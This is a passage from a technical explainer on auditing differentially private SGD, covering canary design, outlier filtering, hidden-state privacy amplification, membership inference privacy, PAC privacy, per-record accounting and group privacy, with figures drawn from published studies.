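The choice of record changes the result sixfold on CIFAR-10, although the proven ε stays the same. Unusual records also seem to leak more than typical ones. In a version of MNIST where three quarters of the digits in each class had one colour, a canary with the rarer colour gave a measured ε of 1.15, compared with 0.04 for one with the common colour.

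### Filtering out the canaries

Modi and colleagues then tried to lower the measured ε without changing the proven one. After each epoch, they scored every record by the largest entry in its gradient and removed the highest-scoring records in each class for the rest of training. They removed five records per class per epoch, which added up to 8 per cent of the training data on MNIST and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10.

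The filter leaves the proven ε unchanged because two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one record after filtering. Suppose the filter removes the k highest-scoring records from each dataset. If the target is among them, its dataset loses the target and k − 1 other records, while the neighbouring dataset loses those k − 1 records and one more. The filtered datasets then differ only in that last record, so the usual composition argument can continue with them. The argument requires each score to depend only on the record and the current private model, since a score based on the average of the data would let one record change the ranking of all the others.

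For the MNIST networks, filtering reduced the measured ε to zero for the altered and ClipBKD images and to 0.69 for the mislabelled one. On CIFAR-10, the highest measured ε for these three images was 0.07. The measured ε for the blank image on MNIST fell from 3.71 to zero. Accuracy fell by no more than about 1.5 points in 24 of 25 combinations of model, dataset and proven ε.

The exception was a network trained on shopping records at ε = 10, whose test accuracy dropped from 87.7 to 83.1 per cent. Its measured ε fell only to 1.28, from 2.05 without the filter, using the Gaussian calculation and a separately chosen threshold. A blank image in CIFAR-10 still gave a measured ε of 0.43 in one test. When the researchers planted 500 mislabelled images, the filter removed about three quarters of them, but the measured ε for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67.

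Canaries are designed to stand out, so a filter that removes outliers may simply remove the auditor's test record. A low measurement then doesn't show that the remaining records are safe, especially since the proof allows the datasets to differ by an ordinary record instead of the canary. Modi and colleagues looked for this problem in 1,000 MNIST models. Even the most exposed ordinary record gave a much weaker signal than the canary did without the filter, and its measured ε was zero when they chose the threshold separately. They also tried to design a detectable image that would avoid the filter, but the filter still removed it well before the end of training, and the final measured ε was zero.

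Attacks with planted gradients were more successful. In one, 500 canary gradients pointed in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones pointed the opposite way, so the two sets cancelled out. Without the filter, the measured ε for all 1,100 together was 4.43. The filter removed the larger gradients and exposed the smaller ones, which raised the measured ε to 27.26, about the highest value measurable with 400 models under the Gaussian calculation. This doesn't contradict the proven ε of 10, which applies to one record rather than 1,100, but it shows that filtering can increase leakage when an attacker knows how the filter works. The researchers could not reproduce this attack with real inputs because they couldn't control the size of the gradients throughout training.

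The filter also disproportionately removes people with unusual data. When only 0.5 per cent of the digits in each class had the rarer colour, it removed every digit of that colour.

### A language model with almost no noise

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap between proven and measured leakage in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, on emails from the energy company Enron, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The noise multiplier was 1/256, so using a record with a full-length gradient once could shift the attacker's number by 256 standard deviations.

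After 2,700 steps, the proven μ was about 13,000 under the cautious assumption that every step uses the record. If five steps use it, which is about the average, the proven μ was 572. A μ of 572 corresponds to an ε above 160,000, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing.

The researchers inserted 3,000 canary texts into the training data once each and held out another 3,000. Their attack measured how much fine-tuning raised the model's probability for each text. Real emails, random strings of words and invented personal details all gave an estimated μ below 1.35, a level at which an attacker could catch 75 per cent of members with a false positive rate of 25 per cent. Only texts that Gemma itself had generated, at settings that make its output unusually random, exceeded this level. Mitchell and colleagues explain that these texts are unusual enough to affect training but similar enough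 to normal language for the limited LoRA parameters to memorise.

An auditor who used only the other canaries might have concluded that this noise was adequate. Even with the best canaries, the estimate was far below 572, but the audit could not have confirmed a value that high. With 3,000 texts in each group, a perfect attack would give an estimate of only 7.17. The experiment shows that known attacks can have only modest success when the guarantee is meaningless, and that the choice of canary can determine whether an audit detects a problem.

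### Low leakage or weak attacks?

Many ordinary records probably leak less than the worst case, because their gradients may be shorter than C, may point in different directions as training proceeds, and may resemble those of many other records. The mislabelled cat barely changed the finished ResNet-18, and the digit with the common colour was almost undetectable. A planted gradient has none of these limitations, so its measured leakage can approach the bound even when a planted image's does not.

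But measured leakage also depends heavily on the auditor's methods. The three one-run audits of correct training code gave 3.3, 4.7 and 6.7 for the same privacy level, only because their analyses differed. On Gemma, a new type of canary revealed leakage that other canaries had missed.

Defences that seemed effective have also failed against later attacks. HAMP, for example, makes a model less confident in its predictions and then hides the remaining differences in confidence. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr defeated it in 2024 with an attack that uses only the predicted labels for 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image. When Modi and colleagues repeated the attack, it detected 28.5 per cent of the planted records under HAMP and 0.95 per cent under their own filter with no added noise, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The filter's result is encouraging, but the attack was designed to break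 defences like HAMP.

A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. A statistically valid audit that measures an ε of 5 shows, at its confidence level, that the true ε is at least 5. An audit that measures zero shows only that one attack, on one dataset and with one canary, did not find enough evidence of leakage. The true ε also covers attacks that nobody has invented. More trials reduce the uncertainty about how well the chosen attack works, but not about how well a better one would work.

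To show that a neural network leaks little, researchers would need a stronger proof for that kind of training or an attack they know to be the best possible. They have such an attack for the linear model, so a low score there would mean low leakage. For a ResNet-18, the best test compares the probability of the finished parameters with and without the record, across every possible sequence of batches and noise, and nobody knows how to calculate that. Until someone does, a developer who reports a measured ε instead of the proven one will appear to offer more privacy if they use a weaker attack.

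## Does releasing only the final model reduce the leakage?

The proven ε of a DP-SGD run covers an attacker who sees every update, but most developers publish only the final model (the hidden-state setting). Hiding the updates never helps the attacker, but how much it reduces leakage depends on the loss function. The reduction is large for some simple losses and zero for some artificial ones. Ordinary neural networks fall somewhere in between, but nobody has proved how large the reduction is for them.

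### Later noise covers earlier contributions

Suppose a run with σ = 0.5 uses the target's record only in its first step, then takes 99 more steps on other records. An attacker who sees the first update can tell N(0, 1) from N(2, 1) with 84 per cent accuracy. The final model contains the same shift but 100 draws of noise instead of one, so the standard deviation of the noise is ten times as large. This reduces μ from 2 to 0.2 and the best attack accuracy to 54 per cent.

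This calculation assumes that the record's first push does not change any later gradient. In real training, every gradient depends on the current model, so later steps can shrink or enlarge the initial difference. For a model with one parameter, a gradient step multiplies the distance between two nearby models by |1 − ηh|, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss. A convex loss, such as that of linear or logistic regression, never has negative curvature. If the loss is also smooth, with curvature that never exceeds some β, and η is at most 2/β, the factor is at most 1. Steps that never increase the distance between two models are called contractive.

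Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved that contractive steps are enough for later noise to help. Take two runs that start a distance s apart and then apply the same T contractive steps, each followed by noise of standard deviation v. The proof divides s into T equal parts and uses each step's noise to hide one of them. Hiding a part of length a adds t·a²/(2v²) to the Rényi divergence of order t, and contraction ensures that the part still to be hidden does not grow. The total is

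D_t ≤ t·s²/(2Tv²)

which is the divergence for a single release with √T times as much noise. The bound is exact when the steps leave distances unchanged, as in the example above.

The earliest records therefore get the most protection in a single pass that uses one record per step. With σ = 1 and 10,000 records, the theorem's bound under substitution adjacency corresponds to μ = 2 for the last record and 0.02 for the first. Unlike amplification by subsampling, this protection holds even if the order is public. Feldman and colleagues suggest ending the run on public records, so that every private record has noise added after it. Their method needs roughly as many public records as the model has parameters to make the error from privacy comparable to ordinary sampling error. For strongly convex losses, whose curvature always exceeds some positive λ, *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion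 Mechanisms* (2019) shows that the number of extra public steps need only be proportional to the logarithm of the number of parameters.

Publishing an average of all the models, a common technique in convex optimisation, may lose the privacy gained by releasing only the final one. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives an example in which the first k steps leave the model unchanged apart from noise, and every later step resets it to zero. The final model reveals nothing about where the run started, but the average still includes the first k models. With a million steps, k = 100 and two starting points that differ by as much as one step's noise, the average gives a μ of about 0.09.

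### A bound that stops growing

Each epoch renews a record's influence while its influence from earlier epochs fades. If the loss is strongly convex and smooth and the learning rate η is small enough, each gradient step multiplies the distance between two parameter vectors by at most 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strong convexity constant, so the influence of old steps shrinks geometrically. Chourasia and colleagues used this in 2021 to prove that the leakage of full-batch training levels off. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) extended the result to small batches.

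One example in their paper has 50 records in batches of two, taken in a fixed order, with λ = 1 and η = 0.02. When the updates are visible, one epoch gives μ = 0.1 and 100 epochs give μ = 1. With hidden updates, the theorem's bound for a record in the last batch never exceeds the divergence for μ = 0.11, however long training continues, so the guarantee stays about as strong as for one visible epoch. For a record in the first batch, the limit is μ = 0.04.

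Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dropped the requirement of strong convexity. They assume instead that training keeps the parameters inside a bounded convex region of diameter R by moving the model back to the nearest point of the region whenever a step leaves it. The losses must be convex and smooth, with gradients no longer than L, and η must be at most 2/β. Let v now be the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient, and n the number of records. Up to a constant factor, and for a wide range of settings, the leakage is

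D_t ≈ (t·L²/(n²v²)) · min{T, nR/(ηL)}

The standard bound keeps growing with T, but this one stops growing at T = nR/(ηL), which is roughly the number of steps it takes two runs to drift to opposite sides of the region.

The proof considers only the last K steps. However different the two runs were before that, their models are at most R apart when those steps begin. The last K steps use different data, which adds leakage proportional to K. The K draws of noise must also hide the initial gap of up to R, which adds leakage proportional to 1/K. Choosing K to balance the two gives the formula, which does not depend on T. Altschuler and Talwar also constructed a problem that leaks this much, so a better proof could improve only the constant.

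The levelling off can come too late to matter. If R and L are both 1, η is 0.1 and there are 50,000 records, it begins after about 500,000 steps, or roughly 1,300 epochs of 390 steps each. Before then, the bound is no better than the standard one. Under strong convexity, the levelling off begins much sooner, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of n instead of n.

### A loss function that remembers everything

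The loss of a neural network is not convex. Where the curvature h is negative, the factor |1 − ηh| exceeds 1, so a gradient step moves nearby models further apart. If including one record moves the model into a different basin of the loss, later steps can take the runs with and without that record to quite different parameters.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, used this freedom to build a loss for which hiding the updates gives no protection at all. The model has a single parameter, which stores two things at once. Its higher digits hold a running total of the evidence for membership, and its lower digits hold the newest noisy value. At each step, the gradient is designed to do the following:

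- It separates the parameter into the stored total and the newest value, v.
- It computes the log-likelihood ratio of v, the quantity that an attacker who saw every update would calculate.
- It adds this ratio to the total and removes v, which leaves room for the next noisy value.

For example, a log ratio of 0.37 becomes 370 in the parameter, and noise with σ = 1 rarely changes the value by more than 3, so rounding to the nearest ten recovers the total. After the last step, the attacker reads off the sum of all the log ratios, which is the statistic the Neyman–Pearson test uses.

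Clipping does not prevent this, because the total gradient is divided among the records in the batch and each contributes only a tiny part. The dataset has to be enormous because Poisson batches vary in size, and in a small dataset that variation would obscure the stored digits. Annamalai used ten billion records with the value 0 and one target record with the value 1.

The audit ran this training 5,000 times with the target and 5,000 times without it. In one setting, with 1,024 steps, a sampling rate of 1 per cent and σ = 0.5, the error rates of an attack on the final parameter almost matched the curve for an attacker who sees every update. The measured ε also matched the proven ε at values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. These results are averages without confidence limits, but the construction explains why we should expect this agreement.

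Ertan and van Dijk's worst-case run also stores every update in the final model, but it relies on a specially designed optimiser. Annamalai changes only the loss, so no one can prove that hiding the updates helps for every loss that DP-SGD might minimise.

### Gradients chosen in advance

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) tests how much the final model of a more ordinary network can leak. The attacker chooses a sequence of gradients before training begins and never sees an intermediate model. Each inserted gradient has the full length C and affects a single parameter. After training, the attacker checks how far that parameter has moved from its starting value.

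When every step included the inserted gradient, the measured ε matched the accountant's for two image networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 250 steps. They matched because, as in the 100-step full-batch run, the best attack adds up all the numbers. The final parameter already contains that sum, so the attacker loses nothing by not seeing its parts. This attack works well on large networks because the other records hardly affect any one parameter. In a network with only 68 parameters, a randomly chosen parameter did not give a tight result, and the attacker had to simulate training first to find one that other records rarely moved.

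Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding updates does not protect a record that every step uses. This holds when nothing is assumed about the loss, but not for every loss, since the bounds for convex losses also cover full-batch training, where every step uses every record. In the convex case, the loss or the boundary of the parameter region limits how much a record's repeated effect can accumulate. Neither limit applies to a crafted gradient on an unconstrained parameter.

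When only every fifth or twenty-fifth step included the gradient, the audits fell below the accountant's bound, by more at the longer interval. They still found much more leakage than an attack with a mislabelled image. The number of insertions stayed at 250, so an attacker who saw the updates would have done equally well, but the final parameter also contained the noise from the steps in between. If the other gradients do not react to the insertions, this extra noise divides μ by √5 or 5.

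A stronger attacker might make the other records' gradients react to the target's contribution. Cebere and colleagues therefore designed a loss for a one-parameter model in which the target contributes only to the first step, where its gradient shifts the parameter by C. After that, the other records push the parameter up if it is above C/2 and down if it is below, as far as clipping allows. This amplifies any difference from the first step.

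The outcome depends on the batch size B. After averaging, each later push has length C and each later draw of noise has standard deviation σC/B. With B = 16 and σ = 1, the push is 16 times the noise, and the parameter almost never crosses back. The measured ε was as high after 25 steps as after the first. With B = 1 and σ = 8, the noise is eight times the push, and many runs change sides before they have moved far apart. The measured ε fell at first and then settled at a positive value, because the accumulated push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the accumulated noise grows only with its square root. In the convex case, by contrast, the leakage of a record used once keeps falling towards zero.

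The low measurements for small batches are weaker evidence than the high ones for large batches. Nobody has proved that this loss is the most harmful one, so a different loss might leak more. The high values may be slightly inflated, because the audits assume a Gaussian trade-off curve and, according to Dorseuil and colleagues, appear to use the best threshold without correcting for that choice. Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai's construction also implicitly needs batches that are large relative to the noise, so neither paper rules out a general benefit for small batches.

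### Theorems for non-convex losses

A theorem can still cover non-convex losses if it adds other conditions. The easiest condition to use is that the model's parameters stay within a bounded region. If two models can never be more than R apart, the noise in the last step limits the leakage regardless of what happened earlier. But R is usually so large compared with one step's noise that this limit is of little use.

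Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, proved a bound that levels off without assuming convexity or smoothness, as long as training keeps the model in a bounded region. They also analysed a version that replaces the bounded region with regularisation, which pulls the model towards zero. Chien and Li (2024) say in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* that the bound depends heavily on subsampling and is no better than the last-step limit for full batches. Cebere and colleagues consider both the bounded region and the strong regularisation that can replace it unrealistic for large networks.

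Chien and Li improve on the last-step limit even for full batches. Besides a bounded region and clipping, they require the gradient to be Hölder continuous:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ H·‖x − y‖^λ

for some constant H and an exponent λ between 0 and 1. This allows the gradient to change steeply but not to jump. Annamalai's loss rounds its parameter and therefore does jump, which is why the two results do not contradict each other.

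The formula for smooth losses (λ = 1) shows how much non-convexity can weaken the protection. Each step may now stretch differences by a factor of up to 1 + ηH. If that factor is 1.1, all the noise added after a difference arises, over any number of steps, can hide it only as well as a single draw about 2.2 times as large as one step's noise. Without stretching, the noise from 100 steps hides a difference as well as a single draw ten times as large, and further steps hide it better still. The bound for non-convex losses therefore takes longer to level off than the convex one and ends higher. Before it levels off, it is no better than standard accounting. Chien and Li expect H to be large for neural networks and do not claim that networks meet the smoothness condition in general. Networks with the popular ReLU activation, whose slope jumps at zero, do not automatically meet it.

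In *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, Kong and Ribero (2024) study a setting closer to common practice, with clipped gradients and batches taken in a fixed cycle. They assume smooth losses and small learning rates. Their privacy bound levels off if the parameters are confined to a bounded region, but otherwise keeps growing with the number of epochs. If no step increased the distance between parameter values, each epoch would add only 1/M of a fixed amount to the bound, where M is the number of rounds per epoch. With clipped gradients, however, their analysis allows each step to increase distances by a factor of about √2, even when the loss is nearly convex. Each epoch then adds about half of the fixed amount.

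More recent papers add special cases. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) again assumes a bounded region and smooth losses, and *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) covers training that estimates gradients from loss values alone. None of these theorems gives a usefully smaller ε for a large network trained in the usual way, so a developer who keeps every intermediate model secret still has to report the ε calculated as if the updates were visible.

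### What ordinary networks might leak

The artificial losses rule out a theorem that hiding intermediate updates reduces leakage for every loss function, but they do not show that ordinary networks leak as much. Annamalai leaves open whether standard losses have some unrecognised property that makes hiding the updates protective. The artificial losses make the model keep a running total of the evidence about one record, and there is no obvious reason why training a network to recognise photographs would do the same.

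*The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) proposes an estimate for such cases. It calculates the leakage as if the loss were linear, so that gradients don't depend on the model and the attacker learns only the sum of the noisy updates from all rounds. For a run with 390 rounds per epoch and σ at the noise floor, the estimated accuracy of the best attack rises from 53 per cent after one epoch to 67 per cent after 25.

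In experiments on images and text, Steinke and colleagues found that existing attacks never exceeded the linear estimate. They also give artificial examples in which the estimate is too low, so it predicts how much leakage known attacks will find but is not a guaranteed upper limit. A developer who relies on it assumes that the network does not amplify a record's early influence.

Someone who controls the starting weights might break that assumption. In 2024 Feng and Tramèr described a network whose architecture and initial weights concentrate a chosen input's gradients almost entirely in one parameter throughout training. A planted record could then replace the gradient that Cebere and colleagues insert. In the same year Annamalai and De Cristofaro measured leakage close to the proven ε using a planted record and adversarially chosen starting weights, when every step used the full dataset.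 However, Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that one record could also steer the other records' gradients, as their artificial loss does.

### Who sees the updates?

Hidden-state results apply only if the intermediate updates stay hidden. In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model on data they keep locally, and a server combines their contributions each round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* notes that the standard private methods for this setting inherently disclose intermediate updates. A participant or server that saves these updates has the sequence of models that standard accounting assumes an attacker sees, even if only the final model is released publicly.

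Modi and colleagues observe that a developer who trains on one central dataset can enforce the hidden-state setting by computing all the gradients in-house and not publishing checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. Releasing a few checkpoints falls between the two settings. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) gives separate bounds for the last model, for several models and for their average, but only for least-squares regression, which is convex.

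## Is the standard adversary too strong, or in some ways too weak?

Hiding the updates is one way to weaken the assumed attacker. Other proposals assume that the attacker does not know the other training records, or measure leakage for the records actually in the dataset instead of the worst possible record. Both approaches can greatly reduce the noise needed to limit attacks if their assumptions hold. But the standard guarantee also leaves gaps that help the attacker, because it covers one record and one training run, while a person may contribute many records and a developer may train many models before publishing one.

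### How other records can hide the target

Suppose a developer publishes a noisy sum with σ = 2, and the target contributes 1 if present, both in units of C. The standard adversary subtracts everyone else's contribution and guesses the target's membership correctly 60 per cent of the time, an advantage of 20 percentage points.

Now suppose that 100 other people each contribute 1 with probability one half, and that the attacker does not know who took part. Their total has a standard deviation of 5, or 5.4 with the added noise. The target shifts the sum by only 0.19 standard deviations, so the best attack accuracy falls to 54 per cent and the advantage to 7 points. Removing the added noise would raise the advantage only to 8 points, because nearly all the protection comes from the attacker not knowing who took part.

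An attacker who learns which other records took part can subtract their gradients and, if no noise was added, identify the target with certainty. The other records also hide the target's gradient only in the directions they share with it. If it points in a direction that no other record shares, an attacker who checks that direction is right 60 per cent of the time, even without knowing which other records took part.

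### Membership inference privacy

*Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) bases a formal guarantee on this kind of ignorance. The developer draws n training records at random from a population and trains a model on them. The attacker knows the population's distribution, the algorithm and the model, but not which records were drawn. The attacker then receives a record that was either in the training set or newly drawn from the population, and must decide which.

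Each record has its own trade-off curve, and the attacker may accept more false positives for some records than for others. An algorithm satisfies f-membership inference privacy (f-MIP) if, at every overall false positive rate a, the attacker's average false negative rate is at least f(a). Any algorithm that satisfies f-DP also satisfies f-MIP with the same curve, so f-MIP, the weaker guarantee, never requires more noise than f-DP.

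It may need none at all. For one step with a batch of n records and d trainable parameters, Leemann and colleagues derive an approximately Gaussian curve with

μ_step = (d + (2n′ − 1)K) / (n′·√(2d + 4n′K))

K measures how unusual the target's gradient is. It is the gradient's squared length after rescaling each direction by how much gradients normally vary in it. Here n′ is n + σ², so noise with σ = 10 counts the same as only 100 extra records. The researchers note that a finer analysis of the noise might improve this.

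Without noise and with large batches, μ_step is about √(K/n), and K is about d for a typical record. For a model with 650 trainable parameters, a batch of 10,400 records gives μ = 0.25 and an attack accuracy of 55 per cent. A model with a million trainable parameters would need batches of 16 million records for the same protection, so the result is of little use for training a whole network without noise.

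The experiments trained few parameters. On CIFAR-10, Leemann and colleagues trained only the 650 parameters in the last layer of a pretrained network, and calculated that the run needed no noise for any μ above 0.86. A μ of 0.86 limits attack accuracy to 67 per cent. Under the standard definition, a run without noise has no finite μ.

The guarantee assumes that nobody has planted records in the training data. The researchers consider this realistic for hospitals and banks, where few people can add records, but it is doubtful for crowdsourced data. Their formula for a whole run also assumes that each step uses a fresh, independent sample, and it holds only in the limit as the number of steps grows, like the central-limit shortcut for DP-SGD.

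Averaging over records can also hide high leakage from a few of them. An f-MIP guarantee with μ = 0.86 permits an attack that is right 93 per cent of the time on one record in every hundred, if the other 99 leak nothing. The formula for μ_step rules this out only if K is large enough to cover the most unusual record. When Leemann and colleagues compared their theory with real attacks, they set K to d, the value for a typical record.

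### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022), named after the learning theory term "probably approximately correct", defines privacy by the failure of a particular attack. The developer specifies how the data are generated and what counts as success, such as identifying a member or reconstructing a record to within some error. The algorithm is private if no attacker who knows the data distribution and the algorithm can succeed with more than a stated probability.

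Let q be the attacker's best success rate before seeing the output and s the rate afterwards. Xiao and Devadas prove that

s·ln(s/q) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

where I is the mutual information between the data and the output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Learning the result of a fair coin flip gives ln 2, or 0.69. For membership inference with even odds, an information budget of 0.25 limits attack accuracy to 83.8 per cent, and a budget of 1/1,024 limits it to 52.2 per cent.

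To meet a budget B, the developer runs the algorithm on many simulated datasets and measures how much the output varies. If the output is a single number with variance V, Gaussian noise with variance V/(2B) is enough. The method requires neither clipping nor a worst-case proof. For outputs with many dimensions, the developer adds more noise in the directions that vary more. If nearly all the variation lies in p directions, the length of the noise vector grows with √p instead of the square root of the full dimension.

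PAC privacy doesn't always require less noise than differential privacy. Suppose 1,000 people each take part with probability one half and contribute 1 to a sum. The variance is 250, so a budget of 0.25 requires noise with a standard deviation of 22. Differential privacy achieves the same limit on attack accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5, even against an attacker who knows who else took part. PAC privacy needs more noise here because its budget limits what the output reveals about all 1,000 people together. Xiao and Devadas also give a bound based on what the output reveals about one record, but they note that it is harder to calculate tightly.

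The method of setting the noise can also add more than necessary. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves that the variance formula is exact only when the noisy output is Gaussian. For a secret that is equally likely to be 1 or −1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.80 nats on the information leaked, although the secret contains only 0.69 nats.

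PAC privacy works best when the output barely depends on which records the developer sampled. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, exploit this by publishing a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Their CIFAR-10 classifier reached 87.79 per cent accuracy, with membership attacks limited to 51.08 per cent accuracy after a million queries. They also used 210,000 private predictions to label public images and trained a new model on them. The new model, which can answer any number of queries, reached 91.86 per cent accuracy, with attacks limited to 50.49 per cent.

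Zhu and colleagues describe the first of these limits as equivalent to differential privacy with ε = 0.04. The two match only in attack accuracy, because an ε of 0.04 would also protect against an attacker who knew every other record. If the attacker knows more than the assumed distribution, both the mutual information and the starting success rate q change, and the developer must recalculate the guarantee.

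Privacy is also harder to guarantee for training than for a single release, because an output that reveals little alone may reveal much more when combined with earlier ones. Previous composition bounds either grew with the square of the number of releases or relied on worst-case noise. Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound that grows only linearly by tracking what an attacker could have inferred so far and adjusting the noise at each release. This is practical for their predictions because they consider a manageable number of possible training sets.

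### Accounting for each record separately

Standard accounting treats every record as if its gradient always had length C. In a full-batch run, a record's own μ is the square root of the sum of its squared gradient lengths over all steps, divided by σC. In the 100-step run with σ = 10, a record whose gradient always has length C/2 has μ = 0.5 instead of 1.

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, use these savings without weakening the adversary. Their algorithm keeps a running total of each record's squared gradient lengths and drops the record when its budget runs out. With a budget that covers 100 full-length steps, the half-length record could stay for 400. Ordinary composition theorems require the privacy loss of every step in advance, but here it depends on the gradient length, which depends on the noise in earlier steps. Feldman and Zrnic prove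 a composition theorem for privacy losses that depend on earlier outputs, so the usual guarantee still covers every record.

The decision to drop a record must depend only on that record and the outputs already published, so that removing one person's record cannot change which other records the algorithm keeps.

Filtering improved accuracy only slightly in well-tuned runs. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent at ε = 0.3 and did not change at ε = 1. With too large a clipping norm, filtering raised accuracy at ε = 0.3 from 84.5 to 92.3 per cent. The method also has to calculate every record's gradient at every step, which removes the main way small batches reduce computation.

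A simpler option is to leave training unchanged and calculate a separate ε for each record. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) did this for a CIFAR-10 model in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The individual values ranged from 1.0 to the worst case of 7.8, with a median of 6.7. About 35 per cent of the images reached the worst case, compared with about 3 per cent on MNIST.

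Records that were harder to learn had weaker protection, a difference that an average over all records would hide. The average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44 per cent higher than for cars, the class with the highest. In a model that predicted gender from face photographs, the racial group with the lowest accuracy had an average ε 35 per cent higher than the group with the highest.

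Yu and colleagues calculate leakage for the particular sequence of models that training produced. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, object that the resulting guarantee would hold only if the intermediate models were not random. They instead fix a dataset and a target, and average the leakage over the models that training might produce.

Their analysis also accounts for similar records. If many images produce almost the same gradient as the target, a batch without the target can produce the same update as a batch with it. For some records, this reduced ε by more than a factor of ten. Correctly classified images tended to be better protected than misclassified ones.

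These lower values apply to one dataset, so an attacker who can change the other records can invalidate them. Thudi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to attackers without enough control over the training data. The individual values are also sensitive, because a high ε can reveal that a record is unusual. Yu and colleagues suggest disclosing each value only to the person it describes, or publishing noisy averages. Feldman and Zrnic point out that an individual bound is not a formal guarantee by itself, because it depends on the data it is supposed to protect.

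### Why might a large ε stop real attacks?

Developers have a strong incentive to accept a large ε because it allows higher accuracy. Modi and colleagues cite a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of 60 per cent at an ε of about 1, compared with De and colleagues' 81 per cent at ε = 8. Leemann and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' observation that models with ε above 5,000 still resist membership attacks to some extent.

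Lowy and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* They define practical membership privacy, which accounts for the attacker's uncertainty about the rest of the dataset. They show that, for two standard ways of adding randomness, including Gaussian noise, a large ε often corresponds to a much smaller value under the new definition.

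In the noisy sum, for example, setting σ = 1/3 gives an ε of about 17 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the standard adversary is right 93 per cent of the time. An attacker who does not know which of the 100 similar people took part is right only 54 per cent of the time.

But that attacker would do no better if the developer added no noise, so a failed attack does not show that training with a large ε protected the data. The noise matters when the attacker knows more or the target is unusual, and in those cases σ = 1/3 allows 93 per cent accuracy. A developer who relies on the attacker's ignorance must also expect it to last, because nobody can withdraw a published model if part of the training data later leaks.

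### Several records from one person

The standard adversary is also too weak in that it tries to detect only one record. If someone contributes four records with the same gradient, instead of one, to a noisy sum with σ = 2, μ rises from 0.5 to 2 and the best attack accuracy rises from 60 to 84 per cent. This is the largest μ that Dong and colleagues' group privacy rule allows for four records.

Spreading the records over different batches does not prevent this. In the earlier example of random allocation, with 1,000 rounds per epoch, 100 epochs and σ = 1, an attack that adds up all the numbers detects one record with 56 per cent accuracy. Four identical records shift the total four times as far, which raises the attack's accuracy to 74 per cent.

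When an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record is extended to a group of k records, ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 2 and four records, ε becomes 8 and δ grows 466-fold. A δ that is small enough for one record may therefore become too large for a person with several.

The guarantee depends on what the developer counts as one unit:

- A record may be one photograph, email or hospital visit. This protects a person fully only if they appear in a single record.
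- A sequence is a fixed length of text used to train a language model. Google's guarantee for VaultGemma, with ε of at most 2, covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. A text of 5,000 tokens fills at least five sequences, for which the group formula gives an ε of 10.
- A user is everything that one person or account contributed. The training program has to know which records belong together.

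Under the group formula, a full-batch run needs 20 times as much noise to protect a user with 20 records. The developer can often use less noise by summing the user's gradients and clipping the sum. If the 20 gradients each have length C and are at right angles to one another, their sum has length of about 4.5C. Clipping the sum at 4.5C leaves it unchanged and requires only 4.5 times as much noise. If all 20 point in the same direction, the developer must either add 20 times as much noise or reduce the user's influence on the model.

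Even user-level protection does not cover what other people write about someone. If 30 colleagues quote a message in their own emails, it appears in all 30 users' data, and removing one account from the training data would leave the other copies in place.

Zhu and colleagues argue that PAC privacy handles groups more easily. If four records enter the training set independently, an attacker who has to guess all four memberships starts with a success rate of one in 16, so the same information budget limits the attacker to a lower success rate. This does not help when a person's records always enter or leave together, because the attacker then starts at one half. The developer also has to include that dependence in the simulations that determine the noise.

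### Tuning and other steps outside the accounted run

The accountant covers the training run that produced the published model. Developers usually try several learning rates, clipping norms and numbers of epochs first. If they choose these settings using private data, the choice itself can reveal membership.

Suppose a hyperparameter search without noise selects a learning rate of 0.1 when the target record is in the data and 0.2 when it is not. An adversary who knows the other records can repeat the search with and without the target and compare the results with the published learning rate. The adversary then knows with certainty whether the target was included, no matter how much noise the final training run used.

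Using DP-SGD for every trial limits the leakage, but each trial still weakens the privacy guarantee for the whole search. If a developer trains 20 models with μ = 0.5 each and chooses one using public test data, composition gives μ = 2.2 for the search. That permits an attack accuracy of up to 87 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the final run alone. The actual leakage may be lower if the developer publishes only one model.

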